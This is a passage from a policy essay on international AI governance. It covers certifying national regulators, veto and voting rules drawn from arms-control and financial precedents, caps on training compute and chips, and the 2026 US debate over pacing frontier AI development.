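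In one version, to be certified, a country would have to require licenses for the development and release of models above a certain size, such as 10^24 FLOP; for companies that use more than a set amount of computing power for training; and for data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A developer with a national license could therefore build and release models that the MIRI draft would ban. The organization would monitor companies directly only if a government asked it to, perhaps because the country was too small to build its own agency.

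Certified countries would enforce the system by refusing imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade rules a condition of certification, so a government would have to enforce them to keep its own market access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) combines similar monitoring of national regulators with a ban on chip exports to countries that fail. Under that plan, regulators might eventually approve large training runs in advance, as they do rocket launches.

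American officials already judge foreign regulators in this way. The Federal Aviation Administration rates other countries' aviation authorities, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add new flights to the United States. Mexico failed in 2021 and regained its rating in 2023. Americans would be less comfortable if a foreign body rated them, but a bad rating would not close an American data center or cancel an American company's license.

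Certification therefore answers most of the sovereignty objection to permits and stop orders. But the trade rules could bring the objection back. If a statute automatically banned imports from any country that lost its certificate, the international body would be deciding what Americans could buy. Congress should instead have an American official decide whether to ban the imports after considering the body's findings.

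The main weakness of certification is that the certifier examines the regulator rather than individual training runs, so a government could pass excellent laws and quietly exempt a favored company. Certification reviews in other fields are often years apart, and a forbidden training run on a large cluster could start and finish between two of them. The proposal also leaves out military AI. Trade sanctions would put real pressure on a small country, but much less on the United States or China. Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of one key market could weaken the whole system. For the United States and China, certification would need the foreign observers and reporting of individual runs that an arms control agreement provides.

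### When AI moves faster than legislatures

Two other arrangements would also leave the final decision with national governments. An international body could issue advisory findings, which no government has to follow, or make rules that take effect after a deadline unless a government opts out. The table compares these arrangements with direct licensing and certification, assuming that Congress has already given an American agency power to act.

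| Arrangement | Who decides for an American company | How fast a new rule could apply | Main cost to other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct licensing | The international body | At once, if American courts allowed it | A court may strike it down |
| Certification of countries | An American regulator | When the regulator adopts the new standard | They see less of each training run |
| Advisory findings | An American regulator | At once, if the regulator agrees | The regulator may ignore the finding |
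| Opt-out with a deadline | An American regulator, unless it lets the deadline pass | On a known date | The United States may opt out |

Congress could strengthen advisory findings by requiring a regulator to answer them. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but cannot change aviation rules. It sends recommendations to the Department of Transportation, which must reply in writing within 90 days. Congress could require an AI regulator to reply within ten days and publish its reasons, leaving out any secrets. Other governments would at least learn quickly whether the United States intended to act.

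A deadline puts more pressure on a slow government. Under the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, a United Nations commission decides which drugs to control, and its decision takes full effect after 180 days. A country may refuse some of the controls in exceptional circumstances, but it must still apply a minimum set. An AI agreement could copy this partial opt-out. A government that rejected a lower training ceiling might still have to report every run above it. To avoid the delegation problem, the American regulator should adopt each change under its own statute, even when the United States has let the international deadline pass without objecting.

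Speed matters less for ordinary progress than the thirty-day power suggests. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a ceiling that starts at 10^24 FLOP must fall to this level after *t* years to allow the same capability:

10^24 ÷ 3^*t* FLOP

The ceiling would fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. The necessary change over thirty days is only about 10 percent. Congress could put such a formula in the statute and have an American agency update the rate of progress every few months. The tariff law in J. W. Hampton similarly set a purpose, a calculation and a maximum change. If Congress allowed the ceiling to fall no lower than 10^23 without a new vote, it would reach that limit after about two years and one month at the assumed rate.

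Belfield expects thresholds to move in the opposite direction. Belfield's plan is meant to regulate the few largest systems, so its threshold rises as they grow, whereas a ceiling meant to hold capability steady has to fall. Negotiators need to settle which kind of threshold they want before they give anyone power to adjust it.

Sudden breakthroughs are harder to plan for. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about seven. That equals roughly two years of ordinary progress. No formula would have predicted it, and a legislature might take months to respond.

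American law has a precedent for emergencies like this. In Touby v. United States (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the attorney general's power to ban a dangerous new drug temporarily without completing the usual procedure. An AI statute could let the American regulator lower the training ceiling for 90 days after a warning from the international body or from its own scientists. It could also let the regulator pause a particular run, with a prompt hearing for the company. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a short pause would delay their work but undo little of it.

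National regulators do not always act at the same time. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day, but the FAA waited until March 13. In three days, a training run on 10,000 H100s can reach about 10^24 FLOP. The national regulator should therefore have to pause the run or reject the request in writing within 24 hours of a stop request, and the foreign observers should learn the answer at the same time.

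Other countries would lose the certainty that an emergency limit applies everywhere from the first day. They would lose less after the thirtieth day, because either Washington or Beijing could let the Director-General's change lapse then anyway. The agreement could make a lower emergency ceiling binding only once both regulators had adopted it, so that one side would not stop while the other continued. Either government could then block the change by doing nothing, and during a real breakthrough the other would have to decide whether to stop only its own companies.

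## Voting rules and vetoes

Even an international body that decides very little needs a voting rule. An American veto is the most direct answer to the complaint that foreigners would decide for the United States, because no foreign majority could impose anything on it. But other powerful members will want the same protection, and a country that is cheating can use its veto to stop the rest from responding.

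### Counting the coalitions

Suppose a council has five members: the United States, China, Britain, India and Japan. Each votes yes or no, so there are 2^5 = 32 combinations of votes. Under a simple majority, a measure needs three yes votes, and 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 combinations pass it. The United States votes no in five of those 16, so an American veto leaves 11. If China also has a veto, both countries must vote yes along with at least one of the other three, which leaves 2^3 − 1 = 7. If the council requires unanimity, only one combination passes the measure.

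| Rule | Combinations that pass a measure | Passed over an American no | Passed over a Chinese no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 16 | 5 | 5 |
| Majority with an American veto | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| Majority with American and Chinese vetoes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Unanimity | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose China has broken the training limit and a measure would declare it in violation. If only the United States has a veto, four combinations can still pass the measure against China's wishes, but none can if China has a veto too. A senator who wants a guarantee that the council will never act against the United States has to expect China to demand the same guarantee, which would protect either country whether or not it had broken the limit.

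A veto is also worth less to each member as more members get one. The other four members can vote in 16 ways, and under a majority rule with only an American veto, the American vote settles the result in 11 of them. Under unanimity it does so in only one, because any other member can block a proposal Washington supports. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites similar calculations for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where American power falls steeply as the required majority rises. These counts measure what a rule allows and don't predict what governments will do, because they treat every combination of votes as equally likely and allies usually vote together.

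### The Security Council and the chemical weapons council

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen members. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can block it by voting no. The United States insisted on this veto. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, Senator Tom Connally of Texas tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show smaller countries what they would be doing if they rejected the veto.

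The Charter partly addresses the problem of a country judging its own case. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but it may vote when the Council considers sanctions or force. Even under a stricter rule, a violator's ally could veto action against it. In April 2018, after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, Russia vetoed an American proposal for investigators who would identify the attackers.

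Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all council members vote within 12 hours to stop it, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If both countries in the dispute sit on the council, 39 members can vote, and any nine of them can ensure the inspection goes ahead by not voting to stop it.

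Russia could not have blocked a challenge inspection in Syria under the Chemical Weapons Convention without persuading about 30 other governments to vote against it. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one instead of launching airstrikes in April 2018. No government had ever requested a challenge inspection, so the voting rule had not been tested on a real accusation.

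Other decisions of substance in the chemical weapons council need two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, and no member has a veto. In July 2020, 29 members voted to condemn Syria for using chemical weapons, and 28 governments could condemn the United States under the same rules. The full conference of parties suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, by 87 votes to 15, with Russia opposed. The penalty was mild, but the Security Council had been unable to impose any.

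### The American share of the IMF

The IMF, which lends to countries in financial trouble, weights each member's vote mainly by its core financial contribution, called a quota. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), major policy decisions need 85 percent of the votes, and the United States has 16.49 percent. The other members therefore cannot reach 85 percent without it. Most daily decisions, such as approving a loan, need only half the votes, so the other members can outvote the United States.

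This arrangement gives Congress a say that a diplomat's veto would not. In December 2023, the IMF's governors approved a 50 percent increase in every member's quota, to take effect only after countries with 85 percent of the quotas agreed. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) lists 132 countries that had agreed by late October 2025, including China, Russia and Iran, but they held only 72.78 percent of the quotas. American consent requires an act of Congress. Presidents Biden and Trump both asked for one. The journalist David Lawder reported that the spending bill passed in March 2026 left it out, so Congress had blocked the increase for more than two years without having to vote against it.

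An AI statute could copy this by barring the American representative from accepting a new obligation until Congress has authorized it. Requiring Senate confirmation of the representative would offer less protection than it seems to. In June 2026, no Senate-confirmed American was serving on the governing boards of the IMF or the World Bank, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), and Treasury civil servants were filling in.

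The IMF veto has also had drawbacks outside the IMF. China's share of world output rose from 3.6 percent in 2000 to 17.7 percent in 2024, but its voting share at the IMF and the World Bank rose far less. The United States let its own share decline to make room for new members but kept enough to preserve its veto. The Congressional Research Service notes that many observers think China's frustration helped lead it to create the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4 percent of the votes, enough to block decisions that need 75 percent. Although a second development bank does little harm, a second AI agreement with looser limits could ruin the first, because countries would join whichever one suited their companies.

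### When the United States opposed a veto

The American plan of 1946 for controlling atomic energy, which Brownell later used to test the Bricker Amendment, would have abolished the veto over punishing violations. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14. The plan drew on the Acheson-Lilienthal report, a State Department study that deliberately left out enforcement, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history. Baruch added penalties for owning a bomb illegally, seizing the international authority's plants, and running a dangerous project without its license.

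Under the Charter, such penalties needed the agreement of all five permanent members. Baruch wanted a simple majority to be enough. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the commission in the speech known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). His main reason was that a long debate would use up the warning time. He thought a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. He proposed no change to the veto on other subjects.

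The commission adopted its report, including the veto ban, by ten votes to none on December 30, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) reported the Soviet delegate's objection that the plan violated the Charter in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The plan went no further. The veto may not have been the decisive obstacle. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

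The vote helps explain why the United States could offer to give up its veto over punishment. Ten of the twelve members were on its side, so majority rule posed little risk to it and a great deal to the Soviet Union. The United States would also have kept its bombs until the controls were working. Although the United States can't count on such majorities today, Baruch's plan is still a useful precedent for an American negotiator, because under it a country can insist on a veto over what it promises while giving up its veto over punishment for breaking that promise.

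### Four vetoes in the MIRI draft

An AI council would face four kinds of decisions, and a veto has different effects on each.

| Decision | What an American veto prevents | What a Chinese veto allows | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| New obligations | A stricter limit that Washington opposes | China can keep an outdated limit in force | None needed; keep the veto |
| Challenge inspections | A search based on a weak accusation | China can hide a data center | The inspection proceeds unless a large majority stops it |
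| Findings of violation | A hostile majority declaring the United States a cheat | China is never officially in breach | The accused member cannot vote |
| Penalties | An order to give up American chips | China pays no price for cheating | The treaty fixes modest penalties in advance |

Scher and colleagues do not separate the four. They apply the same consensus rule to every "proactive" decision of the initial two-member council, including approval of a challenge inspection. They say they modeled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed its voting rule. Either of the two members could block an inspection under the MIRI draft, whereas blocking one under the convention takes 31 votes out of 41. The draft's articles on the council, inspections and disputes do not require an accused member to abstain.

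If American intelligence found signs of an undeclared cluster in western China, the Chinese member could therefore refuse to approve the inspection. France could not do the same because it would have no vote. The rule weakens inspections of the two countries that do most of the world's advanced AI development. Satellites, whistleblowers and monitors at declared sites would still provide evidence, so the rule would do the most damage at hidden sites, which challenge inspections exist to find.

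Making the accused abstain would not be enough on a council of two, since the accuser would then decide alone. That is acceptable for inspections, because the draft's yearly cap and the American warrant rules would still restrain an abusive accuser. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty gave each side a similar right at declared missile sites, starting with 20 short-notice visits a year. The United States would have to tolerate some visits it considered pointless.

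Findings of violation need different treatment, because a government shouldn't judge its own accusation. Neutral members would help. In the five-member council, suppose the United States is accused and may not vote, and a finding needs three of the other four votes. Five of the 16 possible vote combinations produce a finding, and in three of them China and two neutral members outvote the third. If the rule instead requires Britain, India and Japan all to agree, only two combinations produce a finding, and China's vote makes no difference in either. This protects the United States from a finding driven by its rival, but one neutral member could also block a finding against a guilty China. If the council stays at two members, it would be better for the technical body to publish the facts and let each government draw its own conclusion.

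The draft's rule on penalties ought to worry Americans more than its rule on findings. After a finding, the council may order extra monitoring, require a country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which can include military strikes. Because these decisions require consensus, the council could do none of this to the United States without American agreement. But as a last resort, any party may take Protective Actions without a vote, so the American veto would not stop a foreign government from claiming a treaty right to bomb a site in the United States. The council would review the strike afterwards, but if that government sat on the council, it could veto any criticism.

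Automatic penalties would be less dangerous. The 2015 Security Council resolution on Iran's nuclear program included a mechanism called snapback. If a party to the nuclear deal complained of serious violations, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so one member could ensure that the sanctions returned. Britain, France and Germany used snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although China and Russia refused to recognize them.

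An AI agreement could cut off a country's access to other parties' advanced chips 30 days after it refuses an inspection, unless every other council member agrees to wait. The Senate would have approved this penalty as part of the agreement, so no foreign body would be inventing a punishment for Americans. However, China could use the clause against the United States, which is a reason to limit the penalty to suspending trade. Iran's case also suggests that automatic penalties work poorly when large economies decline to apply them.

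### The empty seat at the seabed authority

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea is a test of whether better voting rules are enough to win American consent, because negotiators rewrote its rules largely to satisfy the United States. The 1982 convention covers navigation, fishing and coastal rights, and it created the International Seabed Authority to control mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. The main resource there is potato-sized rocks rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese.

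President Reagan publicly accepted most of the convention but objected to its mining rules. In January 1982 he demanded that the treaty not discourage mining, that it give qualified companies assured access, and that American influence over decisions reflect American interests and financial contributions. He also demanded that no amendment bind the United States without the Senate's consent and that companies not be forced to hand over their technology. The final text did not satisfy him because it limited production, required miners to sell technology to the authority's own mining company, and allowed three-quarters of the parties to impose amendments on the rest after a review conference. The United States voted against the convention in April 1982 and refused to sign it.

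A supplementary agreement in 1994 removed the production limits, the compulsory technology sales and the review conference's special amendment power. It also changed voting in the authority's 36-member council. The 1982 text gave a seat to the largest consumer of the minerals, which might not always be the United States. The 1994 agreement reserves a seat for the country that had the world's largest economy when the convention took effect in November 1994, so the United States would hold that seat permanently if it joined.

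The council now has groups of members, called chambers, for consumers, investors, exporters and developing countries. If the council can't reach consensus, an ordinary decision needs two-thirds of the votes, and a majority of any chamber can block it. The reserved American seat is in the consumers' chamber, which has four members, so the United States would need two allies there to block a decision. One of the other seats is reserved for the largest economy in Eastern Europe, which is Russia, and China has held another, so at least one of those allies would have to be Russia or China.

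The United States would have a full veto over some larger matters, because the seabed authority's council must act by consensus to adopt mining regulations, recommend how to share revenue and approve amendments to the seabed rules. For mining licenses, the 1994 agreement uses a reversed vote much like the one for chemical inspections. If the authority's expert commission recommends a company's plan, the plan goes ahead unless two-thirds of the council, including a majority in every chamber, votes to reject it. This would give an American company strong protection against a hostile council.

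President Clinton sent the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and the agreement revising it to the Senate in October 1994. The Foreign Relations Committee approved them in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted. In 2012, opponents announced that they had 34 senators, enough to defeat them. About 170 parties have joined the convention, but the United States has not.

Critics also objected to the payments the convention requires. Countries that drill for oil on the continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore must eventually pay up to 7 percent of the value of production through the authority, which passes the money to other countries. An American veto over the formula for sharing the money would not cancel the duty to pay. Critics feared, too, that foreign governments would use the convention's compulsory arbitration to sue the United States over pollution or climate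 change. And they doubted that the United States needed the treaty, since its navy already exercised the navigation rights in it and Congress had passed a seabed mining law in 1980.

Supporters could answer some of these objections, for example by noting that a country may exempt military activities from arbitration. But the voting rules were only one reason for opposition. Reagan wrote in his diary in June 1982 that he would not sign even without the mining provisions. The 1994 changes met most of his public demands but did not persuade the senators who objected to the rest of the treaty or to the existence of such an authority.

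American policy has since moved further from the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under the 1980 law, and The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days. By September 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had certified the firm's exploration application, an early step toward a license and the first such certification of Trump's presidency. The Center for Biological Diversity and another conservation group sued because the agency had not released the relevant documents, according to the center's press release *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that the company expected a ruling by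 mid-December on both exploration and commercial mining.

James (2026) objects in *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed* that Washington is letting companies bypass UN protections. The administration has also opened American waters, where the authority has no power. Tomassoni (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* that the administration awarded the first exploration leases there in November, after a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres. The authority's council is still negotiating its mining regulations, which need consensus, so an American member could have blocked any version it disliked.

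An AI agreement, unlike the seabed authority, could not work without the United States. If the Senate rejected the agreement and the United States kept licensing large training runs, China would have little reason to keep its own promise. Negotiators could specify that the agreement takes effect only after both countries ratify it. That would give the Senate a veto over the whole agreement, which is as much protection as any sovereigntist could ask for. The nuclear test ban treaty has a similar rule covering 44 named countries, and it has not taken effect since it opened for signature in 1996.

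## Caps on computing power

Inspections and permits reduce a country's secrecy somewhat and cause some delay. A cap on computing power can be a greater burden, because it may forbid the country to use chips it already owns or to train models it knows how to build. Critics say that a cap would give up an American lead, bind the United States while others cheat, and deprive American companies of property and business. The strength of these objections depends on what the agreement caps.

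### What an agreement could cap

The MIRI draft limits the size of a single training run. Under such a limit, a country may own any number of chips, as long as each run stays within the limit. A national ceiling would instead cover every AI chip in the country, including those that only run finished models for customers. An agreement could also limit how fast a country's stock of chips grows, or set a minimum time between generations of models.

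Scher and colleagues want to limit the computing power used to train models, so that development stops before a dangerous model exists. Capping what models can do would be more direct, but they argue that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which takes more intrusive monitoring.

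Companies that favor slowing AI development have not settled what they would slow. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, Anton Leicht lists three candidates: the models' capabilities, the allocation of computing power, and how a company divides its resources between running current systems and developing new ones.

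### Who gives up what

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had catalogued, and China about 15 percent. The catalogue was incomplete and both countries have built a great deal since, but newer figures also show a large American lead. Anthropic, an American AI company, says that democracies hold a "substantial lead in compute". It projects that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will reach 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to the news site Tokenfeed's summary of its analysis. Those figures are for two companies rather than two countries, and Chinese firms also own Nvidia chips. A rough comparison would give the United States 75 units of computing power and China 15.

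| Cap | What the United States gives up | What China gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling of 15 units | 60 units, or 80 percent of its chips | Growth |
| Equal ceiling of 75 units | Growth | Nothing until it has five times as many chips |
| Five-to-one ratio at present levels | Growth | Growth and any hope of parity |
| Growth of 20 percent a year for each | Faster growth | Faster growth and any hope of parity |
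| Growth of 5 units a year for each | Half of its relative lead in five years | Faster growth |
| 10^26 FLOP per training run | Larger models than China can train | Larger models, if it could have trained them |

No equal ceiling on computing power preserves the American lead. The United States now has 75 units and China has 15. If the ceiling is *C* units, somewhere between those levels, the United States must idle 75 − *C* units and China may add *C* − 15. These two amounts always sum to 60, the entire present gap.

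The effect of a growth limit on the American lead depends on whether the limit is a percentage or a fixed number of chips. If the United States starts with 75 units and the other country with 15, growth of 20 percent a year would give them about 187 and 37 after five years. The ratio would stay at five to one, but the gap would more than double. If each country could instead add five units a year, they would have 100 and 40, and the American advantage would fall to two and a half to one.

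A limit on the size of each training run would not require any country to idle its chips. At the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 8,000 H100s for a year. If the United States had a million H100s and another country had 200,000, they could complete 125 and 25 such runs a year, respectively. Both could build the largest permitted model, so the United States would lose its advantage in model size. It could still run five times as many experiments and deploy five times as many copies of its models, which may matter as much as model size to an economy or an army.

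The objection about the American lead also depends on what would happen without an agreement. If export controls hold and Huawei falls further behind, the United States would give up a lead that was going to grow by accepting a five-to-one ratio. If China makes or smuggles more chips than Anthropic expects, the same ratio would protect the American lead.

### Battleships, missiles and bomb tests

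The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships and similar large warships by a ratio of five to five to three, allowing the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000. It also limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and suspended most new construction for ten years. The United States had opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 ships, half of them still under construction. The Senate consented to the treaty by 74 votes to one.

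Japan accepted a smaller share of battleships under the Washington Naval Treaty in return for a promise from the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. China would probably ask for an end to American export controls in return for accepting a smaller share of chips, but many American supporters of an agreement want to keep those controls. The naval ratio also caused lasting resentment in the Japanese navy. Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936. While it was in force, the navies competed in building cruisers, whose numbers it did not limit. Under a cap on training, companies would similarly put more effort into better algorithms, or into letting finished models compute for longer before they answer.

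The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers for five years at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The Nixon administration accepted the lower American limit because the agreement did not count bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States was ahead in both. Some American senators objected, including Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington. His amendment to the resolution approving SALT I asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to levels "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". The Senate adopted it 56 to 35, and in 1974 the two governments agreed that each could have a combined total of 2,400 missiles and bombers.

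Jackson's wording rules out a lower limit for the United States but allows a higher one, so a five-to-one ratio in chips in America's favor would meet it. Equality helped the United States in 1972 because it was behind in the weapons that SALT I counted, but equal limits on chips would help China. However, China can make Jackson's argument too, and a Chinese leader would find it hard to sign a public promise of permanent inferiority.

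A limit on each training run avoids this because both countries accept the same number. Its closest precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which barred underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but did not limit the number of tests. Both governments said they would observe the limit from 1976, although the Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990.

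The delay was largely due to problems with measurement. American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, but they were estimating yields from distant tremors, and explosions of different yields can produce the same tremor in different rock. A new protocol in 1990 allowed measurements at the test site, and the Senate then consented to ratification by 98 to 0. The two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. An AI agreement would need similar rules on how to count operations at different levels of precision, whether later training of the same model adds to its total, and how large an error to allow.

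### Treaty or statute

Congress approved SALT I by majority votes in both houses, as a 1961 arms control law allowed, rather than as a treaty. The Senate later tried to stop arms agreements from being approved this way. In condition 25 of its consent to the Chemical Weapons Convention, it said it would consider agreements limiting American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only as treaties.

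Condition 25 states an intention of the 1997 Senate and does not bind later Senates or the House. It is also unclear whether the condition covers chips. A limit on commercial training runs might not count as a limit on armaments, but a ceiling that included the Pentagon's chips almost certainly would. If a president submitted such a ceiling to both houses as an ordinary bill, opponents would have a procedural objection in addition to their others.

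The commerce power that would let Congress license training runs also lets it limit quantities. In Wickard v. Filburn (1942), the Supreme Court upheld a penalty on an Ohio farmer who had exceeded his federal wheat quota, even though he fed much of the wheat to his own animals. A company that trained a model only for its own use would be in much the same position.

### Paying for idle chips

The government would have to pay for chips it seized, but an order to stop using chips is a regulation. Owners who seek compensation for a regulation usually lose. In 1942 the War Production Board closed the country's nonessential gold mines, partly to free miners for more useful work. The owners sued, and in United States v. Central Eureka Mining (1958) the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing, because it had never taken possession of the mines.

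Courts now generally use the test from Penn Central v. New York City (1978) to decide whether a regulation is a taking that requires compensation. They weigh the owner's economic loss, the reasonable expectations behind the investment, and the character of the government's action. A ceiling on single training runs should pass easily, since the chips could still serve customers. An equal national ceiling that idled 80 percent of American chips would be much harder to defend, though a company that bought its chips after years of public debate about limits could not easily claim surprise.

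A total loss of value gives landowners a stronger claim. In Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council (1992), the Court said that a rule leaving land with no economic use normally requires payment. Owners of other kinds of property, such as chips, have less protection, because the Court added that they should expect that a new regulation might make their goods worthless.

Chip owners might have a stronger case if they challenged the length of a pause. In Tahoe-Sierra (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A vacant lot can still be built on after 32 months, but a chip may have lost most of its value to newer models by then, so a temporary ban on using it could amount to a permanent loss. No court has applied Tahoe-Sierra to equipment that ages so fast.

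Congress could compensate chip owners even if the Constitution did not require it. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, a million H100s cost about $31 billion. In 2004 Congress ended the federal tobacco quota by paying quota holders and growers about $10 billion, which it collected from cigarette makers. A similar fund for chip owners would weaken the property objection without reducing the assurance that the agreement gives other countries.

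### The American debate in 2026

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nearly 1,400 had signed by mid-September, according to Leicht and Singer. The letter called for verification tools and international coordination but did not propose a numerical limit. Fortune (2026) explained that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals, and that many people fear a pause would give China the lead.

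In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. His main concern was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead.

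David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, replied that the companies were free to slow down, and that if they feared superintelligence they could agree among themselves not to build it (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to an approval process that would replace product liability. Sacks is right that a company can pause its own work without permission, but his reply does not solve the problem of rivals. Antitrust law exists to prevent conduct such as competitors agreeing to hold back products, and a company that declined to join such an agreement could keep building.

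Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, also opposed a moratorium and warned about China (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Trump told the United Nations that he rejected limits on AI development because the technology was critical to American superiority, according to the Greek news site Enikos (2026). China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering", though Leicht and Singer think that position could change if Chinese companies see dangerous behavior in their own models.

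On September 23, the day before a summit with Xi Jinping, seventeen Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland asked Trump to seek a formal agreement on testing and oversight and to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they treated enforcement as central and cited the verified arms agreements with the Soviet Union. At about the same time, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, pressed Trump to restrict China's access to American chips. The two requests are compatible, but China would probably not accept a pause while the United States tightened chip controls. The summit created a channel for handling AI incidents but set no limits, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A treaty would need 67 votes in a full Senate, and the seventeen senators make up only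 about a quarter of that.

In October, Sacks criticized the threshold in a draft bill that would have treated models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. He warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He has a point about any fixed threshold, because training of a given size becomes cheaper every year. The MIRI draft's ban starts at a tenth of the bill's threshold, so his objection would apply even more strongly to it.

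Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, put more weight on time. It calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. It proposes holding talks with China while keeping export controls in place, and passing a law that sets speed limits on AI that improves AI. The law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The technology writer Michael Parekh (2026) adds that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

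*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also asking for strict limits by early December. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they govern. Large companies can afford audits that would burden a small rival, but the objection applies poorly to a wait between generations, which delays the leaders most.

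A wait imposed only on American companies would use up some of the country's lead over China. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If each wait stopped all progress, two waits of 90 days or three of 60 would exhaust that lead. The actual loss would be smaller, since people could keep working on the next model without using the new one.

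Chinese progress also depends partly on American progress. Chhabra (2025) told senators that Chinese laboratories train smaller models to imitate American ones, which helps make up for their shortage of computing power. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* concludes that slowing American companies would slow China too, and suggests starting with domestic limits. That is plausible for laboratories that copy American models, but the effect would shrink as Chinese developers narrowed the gap and had less to learn by copying.

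### Making a limit depend on the other side

To address each country's fear of being the only one to comply, the agreement could require both to declare their chips and accept monitoring first, and start the limit only when each has certified that it can check the other. Scher and colleagues propose a similar staged approach that begins with transparency measures. The Senate followed a similar order with the nuclear test limit, waiting for the 1990 verification protocol before approving it.

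A drawback of waiting is that both countries can keep training until the limit begins. A ratio based on chips held on the starting day would also reward whichever country bought the most beforehand. Negotiators could instead base the ratio on the stocks held on the day of signing. Another advantage of a limit on each training run is that it needs no such baseline.

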